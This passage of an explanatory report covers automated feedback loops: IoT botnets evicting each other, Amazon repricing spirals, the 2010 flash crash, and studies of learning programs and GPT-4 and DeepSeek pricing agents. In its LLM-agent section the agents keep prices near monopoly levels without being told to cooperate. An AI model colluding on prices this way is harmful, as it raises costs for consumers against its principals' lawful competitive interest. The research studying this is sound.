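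The malware authors did respond to each other. Griffioen tracked which variants introduced new passwords and which adopted them later. Authors with small botnets mostly copied from larger ones, while the two largest botnets relied mainly on passwords their own authors had introduced. Other authors looked for devices that nobody else wanted. After Masuta's author added the password for an old video recorder, the botnet grew from 810 devices in Vietnam to 3,455 in one day.

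This is a feedback loop, but each trip round it passed through a person who had to notice what a rival had done, write new code and release it. The delays that Griffioen, Herwig and colleagues and Antonakakis and colleagues measured differ accordingly:

| Change | Who or what made it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai removes rivals from a device | The program | Soon after it arrives |
| A botnet retakes a device it lost in a restart | Mostly programs | 1.5 hours on average |
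| Hajime exploits newly published router flaws | Hajime's author | 10 days after publication |
| Hajime exploits a router flaw that Mirai was using | Hajime's author | 31 days after Mirai |
| Mirai gains the ability to remove rivals | Mirai's authors | About 8 weeks after launch |

Once an author released a change, programs spread it within hours, as happened with Masuta in Vietnam and Hajime in March 2018. Anyone trying to stop the contest would have had days or weeks to act before a release, but very little time after it.

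Updating the malware did not reliably produce a larger botnet. Antonakakis and colleagues describe one group of control servers whose operators kept adding passwords for the malware to try, but which ranked 19th of 33 by their measure of size. The group that ranked first, and that attacked Dyn, showed no sign of having changed its program. A malware developer who saw these results would have had little reason to respond to every change a rival made.

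Moving from evicting rival programs to destroying devices was also a person's decision. Neither Mirai nor Hajime was programmed to start destroying devices after losing enough of them. The Janitor concluded that the devices were beyond saving and wrote a different program, BrickerBot, to destroy them. Another choice was possible, since Hajime's author faced the same insecure devices and chose to occupy them.

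BrickerBot's individual attacks may well have been automatic. If DrCry's description is accurate, BrickerBot hacked back, which would make it the closest thing in this contest to an automated out-of-network response. The people who lost routers or cameras to it usually had no idea that their devices were attacking anyone. The exchange ended there because a destroyed device could not be used to attack again, and no known botnet responded to BrickerBot by becoming more destructive.

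*The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (Böck, Sundermann and colleagues, 2023) tracked Hajime and Mozi, a newer relative of Mirai, from July 2022 to February 2023. Nobody had updated Hajime since 2018, and police had arrested Mozi's operators in 2021, but both programs were still spreading by themselves. On an average day, Hajime was running on about 14,000 devices and Mozi on about 17,000. Hajime shrank by an average of 11.5 devices a day and Mozi by 1.3.

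The two botnets rarely overlapped, with both present at fewer than 1 percent of infected internet addresses on any given day. Böck and colleagues found 16,221 addresses where both programs had appeared, but most of these were probably homes or offices where several devices shared one address. Only 611 cases looked as if one program might have taken a device from the other, and the researchers consider even that number too high.

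Böck and colleagues attribute this mainly to the different flaws the two programs exploit. Hajime used 10 ways of getting into devices and Mozi 15, but they had only four in common. All of these methods had been public for years, so either program's author could have added the missing ones. The researchers suspect that the two authors deliberately avoided each other to have some devices to themselves. If so, competition had made the programs less likely to fight. The study is weaker evidence about how unattended programs behave in a conflict, because these two seldom met and so had few chances to react to each other.

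### Evictions in 2025 and 2026

Almost ten years after the release of Mirai's code, devices with default passwords were still easy to find and a common target, according to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*. But the largest botnets are now much bigger, and they infect many of their devices in other ways. Kimwolf, which spread mainly through unofficial Android television boxes, had infected more than two million devices by January 2026.

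Botnets still evict one another. Aisuru, which researchers exposed in August 2024, detects and disables competing malware such as Rapper Bot, according to the security company SecPod. It also disguises itself from the tools rivals use to find and stop it. Malware authors add this kind of countermeasure after seeing what rivals do, but the disabling happens automatically on each device.

In August 2025 US authorities arrested the alleged operator of Rapper Bot and shut the botnet down. This freed about 95,000 devices, and Aisuru took over more than a quarter of them, according to Cryptopolitan's *FBI takes down major botnet but accidentally frees 95,000 devices* (2025), which cites a report in The Wall Street Journal. The shutdown left the devices as insecure as before. Nixon had described much the same problem seven years earlier, in a warning about restarting devices that held abandoned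 copies of Mirai.

The freed devices explain only a small part of Aisuru's growth. A quarter of 95,000 is about 24,000 devices. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet*, which covers late September to early November 2025, estimates that Aisuru had some 500,000, twice as many as four weeks earlier. Its operators allegedly gained some of the new devices by tampering with a manufacturer's software update. If so, they didn't have to search for those devices or take them from anyone.

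Larger disruptions followed. By January 2026, network companies had cut off more than 550 control servers belonging to the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets, according to FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* (2026). In March, US, Canadian and German authorities acted against both botnets and two others, JackSkid and Mossad. The four had compromised more than three million devices, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Tag Archives*.

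Later botnets have continued this competition. KrebsOnSecurity's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026) reports that publicity about how Kimwolf spread slowed it somewhat, but that several new botnets then copied its methods and competed for the same devices. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* describes a newer botnet that runs on tens of thousands of Android television devices and aggressively removes other malware, much as Mirai did in 2016.

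Aisuru's operators were still adapting by hand. After its exposure in 2024, the botnet went quiet in September and returned with one new variant in October and another in late November, according to APNIC's *Botnets never die* (2025). The security company Bitsight was tracking Aisuru when the authorities acted against the botnet in 2026. The company's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* describes how the operators scrambled to recover and how the botnet later began to search for vulnerable devices inside the home and office networks it had already entered.

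## Pricing programs that raised each other's prices

Unlike Welchia and Mirai, pricing programs often change their behaviour in response to rival programs, because each one uses the prices that others set. In the spring of 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other for at least ten days, and probably for weeks, before anyone intervened.

*The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's 1992 classic of developmental biology, was out of print when a researcher in the laboratory of Michael Eisen, a biologist at Berkeley, wanted an extra copy. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. Eisen (2011) recalls in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that at first he suspected a joke. But both sellers had thousands of customer ratings, and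 the next day both prices were close to $2.8 million. Eisen kept watching the page until the pattern was clear.

### Two rules that made sense alone

Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Several hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. This pattern continued without exception for the next week.

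Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a tiny margin. Bordeebook's rule is harder to explain, because a seller that always charges 27 percent more than its only rival should seldom sell anything. Eisen's preferred explanation is that bordeebook did not have the book. It had far more customer ratings than most sellers, so some buyers might pay extra to deal with it. If one did, bordeebook would have to buy a copy elsewhere and resell it, and the higher price would cover the cost. This is a guess from the prices, but it fits them well.

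Either rule would have worked against a rival whose price did not change. Neither rule accounted for the used copies at $35.54, what the book had cost, or whether anyone was buying.

### The gain of the loop

Suppose bordeebook's price is *P*. Profnath then charges 0.9983 × *P*, and bordeebook responds with

1.270589 × 0.9983 × *P* = 1.2684 × *P*

The gain of the loop is therefore about 1.27.

The recorded prices fit this closely. Starting from $2,198,177.95, two cycles give $3,536,675, which is what Eisen saw at the end of the second day. Ten cycles give about $23,698,700, some $40 more than the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. (The small difference comes from rounding the two factors.)

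On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's program then set its price at $134.97. At one cycle a day, the same two rules would need about 51 cycles, or a little over seven weeks, to raise the price from $134.97 back to the peak. If the original climb had started from a similar price, it would have been under way for about six weeks when Eisen's colleague went to buy the book.

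Prices could also have spiraled downward with the same markup. If profnath had undercut bordeebook by 25 percent, each cycle would have multiplied the price by 0.75 × 1.270589, or about 0.95, halving it roughly every two weeks. A discount of just over 21 percent would have kept prices steady, and any larger discount would have made them fall. Whether the price rose or fell depended on the product of the two factors, so it makes little sense to ask which seller had the faulty rule.

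Pricing programs can also push prices down by a fixed amount each cycle. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, quotes a Financial Times report that sellers could tell their software to always stay $1 below their rivals. If two sellers both did this, the price would fall by $2 a cycle until something stopped it, and a $35.54 book would be free in 18 cycles.

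### A slow loop that nobody watched

Unlike the flash crash, this climb was slow, with each round of repricing taking a day. Anyone at either company who looked at the listing could have stopped it by entering a new price, as somebody apparently did in the end. The case therefore supports Velez-Green's call to keep a person in the decision, but not the separate worry that programs act too fast for people to keep up, because nobody was monitoring the prices as they rose.

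The other missing safeguard was a price limit. Eisen noted that neither program had a built-in sanity check on its prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that many commercial programs let sellers set a minimum and a maximum. With prices starting at $134.97, a $500 maximum in either program would have stopped the climb within a week.

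Somebody corrected the price, but by 23 April, four days later, it had climbed back to $237.19, according to Anderson in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*. That figure does not fit the old rules, which would have taken bordeebook's price from $134.97 to $171, $217 and then $275, so one of the sellers may have changed something.

Eisen thought there must have been other such spirals. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that more than a third of the sellers had automated their pricing by 2015. Small spirals that a limit or an attentive seller stopped early would have left little trace.

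### The penny prices of December 2014

Prices can also go badly wrong for many sellers at once without a feedback loop between their prices. On 12 December 2014, between 7 and 8 p.m., sellers using a program called RepricerExpress had their goods listed on Amazon's British site for as little as a penny. One seller of video games had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78, according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014). The Independent's *Amazon 1p glitch* put the possible losses to retailers at hundreds of thousands of pounds. Amazon said it had cancelled the "vast majority" of the orders, according to Engadget's *Amazon UK glitch sells thousands of products for a penny* (2014).

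Accounts of the cause conflict. Smith (2014) wrote in *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell for a penny on Amazon* that the software had generated a "self-reinforcing loop" of price cuts. Tinuiti, a marketing agency, noted that RepricerExpress had given no official cause.

A fault in the shared software seems more likely than a price war. Sellers who undercut each other must be selling the same item, and each should stop at the minimum it has set. Here the prices of many kinds of goods collapsed within the same hour, and the sellers shared a software supplier. If the software was at fault, this was a single failure that affected many sellers, and each seller's price would have fallen to a penny even if its rivals' prices had stayed fixed.

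The fault was also easier to repair than the book price. According to the trade site ChannelX, the supplier had a fix in place by 8 p.m. One company could correct the fault for all its customers, whereas nobody was responsible for the loop between profnath and bordeebook. The hour of mispricing still cost much more, because many people will buy goods priced at a penny.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

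The booksellers' programs responded only to a rival's price. A program that also takes its own profits into account has a reason to stop raising its price, because beyond some point the lost sales outweigh the gain from charging more. Economists worry that such programs will settle at a price that is stable but too high.

Calvano and colleagues tested this with Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table estimating how profitable each action is in each situation and updates it by trial and error. Two simulated sellers offered similar products that cost $1 each to supply. In each period they chose from 15 prices, using only the prices both had charged in the previous period as input. The competitive price, at which neither seller can gain by changing its own price alone, is about $1.47. A monopolist selling both products would charge about $1.92.

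The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and measured how far profits had moved from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π is the average profit per seller, πᴺ the profit at competitive prices and πᴹ the profit under monopoly. Δ was between 70 and 90 percent, although the programs could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

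Calvano and colleagues tested what kept prices high by forcing one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its own price, and both then returned to the old price, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money in more than 95 percent of cases. The responding cut was about equally deep whatever the size of the forced one. When both programs had been charging $1.78 and one was forced down to $1.74, the other dropped to about $1.54, a cut nearly six times as large.

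A single number for gain can mislead here. The first response amplified the disturbance, but later ones shrank it because the programs had also learned to raise their prices again after a price war, so heavy retaliation did not lead to a runaway. The experiment could not have produced a spiral like the fly book's anyway, because the highest of the 15 prices was only slightly above the monopoly price. But the programs seldom went even that high, so this limit was probably not what prevented a spiral.

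The main objection is that Q-learning is slow. With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or eight years at five minutes per period. Sellers could first train their programs in a simulation, but when Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, Δ fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then recovered much faster than it had first risen. Δ was also lower with more competitors, at 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four.

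Another objection is that Q-learning may be unusual. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tried seven other learning methods in all 28 possible pairings. The products were identical, so the cheaper seller got every customer. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings ended up close to the competitive price. Identical products make competition harsher, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Calvano and colleagues still found a Δ above 77 percent when they made the products in their study identical. The choice of learning method seems to matter a great deal.

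### Evidence from German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. No public record shows which stations adopted it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) looked for abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes happened around the time the software arrived. Because stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, the researchers relied on decisions by the brands' headquarters, which influence whether a station adopts but depend less on its local market.

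In an earlier version of the work, Assad reported that adopting a pricing program raised margins by 9 percent, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where there were exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted a program and rose by 28 percent if both did. This is the pattern expected if the interaction between the programs raised margins.

However, a shared supplier could produce the same pattern. Harrington (2024) names one, a2i Systems, whose software many German stations adopted. If two neighbouring stations bought the same product, their margins may have risen because its designer chose a rule that suits both, even if the programs learned little from each other. The published margins alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

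Pricing software can also lower prices. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, summarises its supporters' arguments. Some evidence suggests that landlords who use the software cut rents sooner in a downturn. In some theoretical models, better demand forecasts give cartel members more reason to undercut the agreed price when sales are about to peak.

### Pricing by language-model agents

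Slow learning is less of an obstacle for language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses the actions, because the model is already trained. Fish and colleagues put two agents based on GPT-4 into a market like the one in the Q-learning study. The researchers instructed them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. In 42 runs of 300 periods each, the agents consistently charged more than the competitive price.

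Small differences in the wording of the agents' instructions had large effects. In half of the runs, the instructions stressed profit a second time, and the agents earned close to monopoly profits. In the other half, the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. When Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set higher prices than it had originally. Sentences about undercutting had the opposite effect. In early 2026, the main results held for the newer GPT-5.2.

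The researchers' estimates of how the agents reacted to each other suggest that a price increase would fade, rather than keep growing as the booksellers' did. With the profit-stressing instructions, an agent's price moved by about 10 cents for every dollar its rival's had moved in the previous period, and by 48 cents for every dollar its own had moved. If something raised both prices by a dollar, about 59 cents of the increase would remain after one period and about half a cent after ten. The increase would fade faster with the other instructions. These estimates are averages, so they could miss a rare spiral, and the instructions also discouraged prices above 2.34 times the monopoly price.

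Real competitors seldom use identical agents. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the agents in the same kind of market, with a smaller, openly available model from DeepSeek. They started from a standard argument about when high prices can last. Let *G* be what a seller gains by undercutting once, *L* what it loses in each later period if its rival notices and returns to the competitive price for good, and *ρ* the probability that the rival notices. Undercutting does not pay if

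*δ* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *ρL*)

where *δ* is the weight that the seller gives to the next period's profit relative to this period's. If *G* and *L* are equal and the rival always notices, a *δ* of one half is enough. If the rival notices only a quarter of the time, *δ* has to be at least 0.8. High prices should therefore be harder to maintain when one seller is impatient or cannot see what the other charges.

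The experiments agreed with this. Each condition had 10 runs of up to 1,000 periods:

| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| Two agents told to value only current profit | $1.47 | about 0% |
| One of each | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two agents, one without the rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that kept learning | $1.58 | 8% |
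| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

Prices never settled in the runs with five agents or with Q-learning, so for those runs the table gives the lowest price in the final period.

The figures for larger groups need care because $1.47 is the competitive price for two sellers. If the other settings stayed the same, the paper's demand formula gives a competitive price of about $1.31 for five sellers, which puts their $1.51 about 15 percent above that. By the same formula, $2.00 is exactly what a monopolist with three products would charge. Adding sellers did weaken the effect, but by less than the percentages suggest.

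The information an agent receives may matter more than the model it runs on. Bichler and colleagues found that agents kept prices high when they set a price every period and saw the full record, including the rival's prices. Agents that received only summaries and updated their pricing every 25 periods drifted towards the competitive price when they faced each other. When the researchers changed one feature at a time, hiding the rival's price and summarising the record had the largest effects. Both changes weaken the influence of one program's price on the other's decisions, though an agent can still detect a rival indirectly through its own sales.

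High prices were also vulnerable to a fast opponent. In one of Bichler and colleagues' runs, a conventional learning program with access to the language-model agent's prices slightly undercut them and earned 71 percent of the combined profit. After about 200 periods, the agent stopped charging a high price, and both prices fell close to the competitive level.

The run most like the fly book case paired a language-model agent with a simple program that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after a period without any. From the third period on, the agent matched the simple program's price exactly. The two then split the customers, so the simple program kept making sales and raising its price, and the agent kept following. In period 21 they reached the highest price the researchers allowed, and they stayed there. This was a single run, but without that limit the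 simple program would have kept raising its price for as long as customers kept buying.

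## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The two booksellers' programs each changed their prices once a day. On financial markets, many more programs react to each other, some within milliseconds. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent in about four and a half minutes, with no news to explain it, and recovered most of the loss within about 15 minutes.

The Dow Jones index fell suddenly by roughly 500 to 650 points. The drop of about 1,000 points cited in many accounts includes losses from earlier in the day.

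### The E-mini and its fastest traders

The fall began in a futures contract called the E-mini S&P 500. Its value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, at $50 per index point, so one contract was worth about $55,000 that day. An investor who owns shares and fears a general fall can hedge by selling E-minis and keeping the shares. If the market drops, the profit on the contracts makes up for the loss on the shares.

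All E-mini trading goes through one electronic exchange, which CME Group runs in Chicago. The exchange keeps an order book, a list of traders' offers to buy or sell, with the price and number of contracts for each. A trader who wants to sell immediately accepts the highest-priced buy orders. A large sale uses up these orders and continues at lower prices, so how far the price falls depends on how many buy orders are waiting.

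High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold positions only briefly. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues identified them from confidential records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. They looked for accounts that traded often without building up a large position, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. In the three days before the crash, these accounts made up 34 percent of trading volume in a market with more than 15,000 accounts. Yet together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts.

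### From 2:32 to 2:45

The official account comes from the staffs of two US regulators: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists their preliminary findings of 18 May and their full report of 30 September.

Traders were already nervous because of bad economic news from Europe, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge. Each minute, the program was set to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take.

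At first other traders absorbed the sales. High-frequency traders built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, also bought E-minis while selling shares, or units of SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. This spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market.

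Between 2:41 and 2:44, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of their contracts, competing with the program for the remaining buyers. They also traded heavily with each other, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. In 14 seconds just before the pause described below, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The order book then held buy orders for fewer than 1,050, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.

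According to the exchange's account, which the SEC has made public, the E-mini fell 12.75 points, or more than 1 percent, in the last half second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts by several traders. The last 6 points of the fall took 5 milliseconds, as stop orders for about 400 contracts went through. These orders sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, so each sale could trigger the next by pushing the price lower.

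The exchange had a circuit breaker that stopped E-mini trading for five seconds if a cascade of stop orders threatened to move the price by more than 6 points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then reopened the market. The circuit breaker stopped trading at 2:45:28. After trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and began to rise. By 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop.

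### The second crisis, in individual shares

The pause applied only to the E-mini. Many shares and exchange-traded funds (funds like SPY, whose units trade like shares) kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. The earlier fall triggered stop orders that many small investors had placed on their shares, and few buyers were left to meet them. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels.

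*The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. According to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, Apple shares, which had cost about $250, briefly traded at nearly $100,000, though the exchange later annulled those trades. Such prices can arise from stub quotes, which are orders that trading firms place far from the market price and do not expect anyone to accept. A program that takes the best available price will accept a stub quote if no other orders are left.

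*Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* attributes the extreme price moves partly to fragmentation, the spread of trading across many separate exchanges and platforms. An order that reaches only one of them finds fewer buyers than the market as a whole contains. Fragmentation of this kind cannot explain the first fall, because the E-mini traded in only one place. (Regulators later introduced automatic halts for individual shares.)

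### How trading volume fed on itself

The day after the official report appeared, a blog post, *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), pointed out a loop in the program's rule. The program's own sales raised trading volume, and higher volume made it sell faster. Kyle adds in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders raised the volume further by passing contracts back and forth. This sped up the program and probably increased its effect on the price.

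A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows when such a loop would run away:

sales next minute = 0.09 × (*B* + *k* × sales now)

Here *B* is the trading that would have happened without the program, and *k* is the number of times each contract it sells changes hands, counting the first sale. Each extra contract sold in one minute leads to a gain of 0.09*k* extra contracts in the next, which exceeds 1 when *k* is above about 11.1.

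Suppose *B* is 20,000 contracts a minute. If every buyer keeps the contracts, *k* is 1 and the program's sales level off at about 2,000 contracts a minute. They level off at about 3,900 if each contract changes hands six times, and at 18,000 if each changes hands ten times. If each contract changes hands twelve times, the program's sales grow by more than 8 percent a minute until it has nothing left to sell.

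Trading figures from CME Group make it possible to compare the model with what happened. The last column shows what the program would have sold at exactly 9 percent of current volume:

| Time | E-minis traded per minute | 9 percent of that |
|---|---|---|
| 2:30 to 2:35 | 14,800 | 1,300 |
| 2:35 to 2:40 | 32,300 | 2,900 |
| 2:40 to 2:45 | 49,500 | 4,500 |
| 2:45 to 2:50 | 55,200 | 5,000 |
| 2:50 to 2:55 | 41,000 | 3,700 |
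| 2:55 to 3:00 | 22,600 | 2,000 |

Between 2:32 and 2:45 the market traded roughly 454,000 contracts, and the program's 35,000 were about 7.7 percent of them. That is close to the share its rule implies. Volume was growing by about 13 percent a minute, so 9 percent of the previous minute's volume was only about 8 percent of the current minute's.

Nobody has published a measurement of *k*, but the figures allow a rough check on whether the gain exceeded 1. In the model, the gain equals the factor by which the program's sales grow each minute, multiplied by the share of all trading that comes from its contracts changing hands. With a growth factor of 1.13, that share would have had to be almost 89 percent for the gain to exceed 1. This seems too high for a day on which many other investors were selling. High-frequency traders and slower market makers, who were the most likely to resell quickly,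 accounted for only about 38 percent of the day's volume, although their share may have been higher in those minutes. The loop probably made the program sell faster without running away on its own.

Trading volume was also highest just after the pause, while the price was recovering. If the program followed its rule, it sold about 25,000 contracts between 2:45 and 2:50, more than in any earlier five-minute period, and the price rose anyway. How fast the program sold therefore cannot explain the crash on its own, and the shortage of buyers before the pause mattered at least as much.

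The stop orders formed a separate loop, in which sales lowered the price and the lower price triggered more sales. Each cycle of the program's loop took about a minute, and the fund company had 13 minutes to switch the program off. The stop-order loop took only milliseconds per cycle, too little time for a person to step in. But each stop order sells only once, so the stop-order loop could continue only while there were more orders below the current price.

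### Whether fast traders caused the crash

In a June 2010 survey, more than 80 percent of US retail financial advisers named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as the main contributor to the volatility on 6 May. The survey appears in *The Flash Crash*, a slide presentation of the research on the CFTC's trading records.

Kirilenko and colleagues tested this by looking at how traders' holdings changed from second to second as prices moved. They estimated the relationship from trading on 3 to 5 May, then checked whether it was different during the crash. For the high-frequency traders it was almost the same while prices fell, with only one estimated effect differing significantly. The slower market makers did change their behaviour.

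The high-frequency traders' holdings were also small compared with the sale. During the main period of selling pressure, investors who were reducing their positions sold about 34,000 contracts more than long-term buyers bought. That is more than eight times the high-frequency traders' largest holdings at any point in the four days. Kyle concludes that their holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash.

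High-frequency traders could still do harm without changing how they traded. On the three days before the crash, they were already good at selling just before the price fell. They normally made 34 percent of the sales that took an existing buy order, but 55 percent of such sales among the last 100 contracts before a price drop and only 15 percent immediately after one. In a market with few buyers, selling this way removes the last buy orders at each price and helps push the price down to the next. Kyle accepts that high-frequency traders softened the fall while they were buying and made it worse once they sold.

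This research is not independent of the official report. The regulators based part of the report on an early version of the research, and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

### Other explanations for the missing buyers

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara attributed the shortage of buyers to what they call order-flow toxicity, roughly the risk that the other party to a trade is better informed. Market makers lose money to better-informed traders, so they have reason to leave when this risk rises. Kirilenko and colleagues note that Easley's group found abnormal toxicity in the hours before the crash. A large sale would have done more damage if market makers were already leaving, so this explanation supplements the official one.

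In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen argue that arbitrage between the futures and stock markets broke down. Normally, when E-minis become cheaper than the corresponding shares, arbitrageurs buy E-minis and sell shares until the prices match, so a large seller in Chicago can in effect draw on buyers in New York. They estimate that this stopped working at about 2:44:27, a minute before the pause, and the program then had to rely on the few buyers in Chicago. A later article in INSEAD Knowledge adds that the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash.

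Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. The E-mini's steep fall had begun more than two minutes before the connection broke, so the break may have deepened the fall but cannot have started it. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that the connection broke because arbitrageurs reached the limits their clearing firms set on their holdings. As the price fell without interruption, they had kept buying E-minis without a chance to resell them. For about three minutes after 2:46:30, SPY was more expensive than the E-mini, at times by five index points or more. Traders who could still take on contracts could have made an easy profit, but apparently there were too few of them.

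Nanex, a company that sells market data, blamed the data systems, arguing that floods of price quotes delayed the information traders received and set off a feedback loop, according to Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*. Nanex also held that the selling program did no harm, because it only placed sell orders and waited for buyers to accept them, and made most of its sales after the lowest point. Nanex was right about the timing, since 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold at the pause. But Menkveld and Yueshen, who had data from Waddell & Reed, found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which sell immediately at whatever price is available.

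Aldrich and colleagues found a different delay, in reports of some SPY trades, which began to arrive later and later around the start of the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports started to be marked as late, and the market recovered almost immediately. Traders who saw wrong prices may sensibly have left the market and returned once they could tell which reports to ignore. But heavy trading could also have caused both the delay and the crash, and Aldrich and colleagues call their finding preliminary.

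The late reports make it harder to tell what the five-second pause achieved. The price began to recover almost as soon as trading resumed, and the official report and many later writers credit the pause. But the label on late trades appeared shortly after the pause, and one crash is not enough to separate their effects. The pause also did not restore the connection between the markets. Before it, buy and sell orders for SPY had reliably adjusted within 7 or 8 milliseconds of a price change in Chicago. This reaction disappeared after the pause and returned only at about 2:55.

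### The case against Navinder Sarao

In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from London, of contributing to the crash through spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade, to mislead others about how many people want to buy or sell. Sarao's program typically kept 600 contracts on sale at each of four price levels, from the fourth-best to the seventh-best in the order book. The authorities argued that these 2,400 contracts made the market look full of sellers and drove the price down.

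Aldrich and colleagues tested this on complete order-book records from 34 days. They estimated that 2,400 additional contracts at those levels lowered the price by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent) over the next five seconds. The E-mini fell by about 500 basis points in the crash, about 37,000 times as much. The estimated effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 6 May. They concluded that Sarao's orders were very unlikely to have caused the crash.

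An average over mostly ordinary days could miss an effect that appears only when a market is already fragile. Aldrich and colleagues say they cannot rule out that some programs watched orders this far from the best price and left the market because of them. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud later in 2016. His plea establishes that he placed deceptive orders, but not what those orders did to the market on 6 May.

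Aldrich and colleagues find the official explanation sufficient. They also built a simulation with two high-frequency traders and a third participant representing everyone else in the market. In the simulation, large sales could cause a crash without any news, and the likelihood of a crash depended on the ratio of fast traders to ordinary ones. This shows that the official explanation is possible, though other causes might produce the same prices.

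### What is settled about the causes

A day after the official report, CFTC commissioner Chilton said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". Later research has mostly supported that view. The sharp fall started in the E-mini, where a very large automated sale met too few buyers, and high-frequency traders did not start it. Researchers still disagree about how much those traders' reselling added to the fall, whether the market would have crashed without the sale, and what ended the fall.

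The size of the sale alone is a poor explanation for the crash. Nautilus calls the order "large but basically unremarkable" and notes that Waddell & Reed had made similar trades for decades. But it was the largest change in any trader's E-mini position so far that year, and Kyle points out that the company sold faster than in other sales of similar size.

Security writers who use the crash as a warning should therefore not call high-frequency traders its main cause. The program's target of 9 percent of trading volume kept it from selling as fast as possible, and it would have sold slowly in a quiet market. The mistake was to treat high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, when part of that volume came from traders passing the same contracts around. Caton's phrase about "individually well designed" algorithms does not really fit this program, since it would have gone on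 selling at any price.

### Thousands of smaller crashes

Much shorter crashes happen often. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8 percent within 1.5 seconds, in which the price changed at least ten times in a row in the same direction. They found 18,520, a dozen or more per trading day. Sudden rises were about as common as sudden falls.

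Johnson and colleagues think these events come from programs acting without people. They compared the events with human reaction times, including the chess grandmaster's 650 milliseconds that Caton also cited. The sizes of events longer than a second followed a power law, a statistical pattern common in market prices, but the pattern broke down among shorter events. They interpret this as a change from a market of people and programs to an "all-machine phase".

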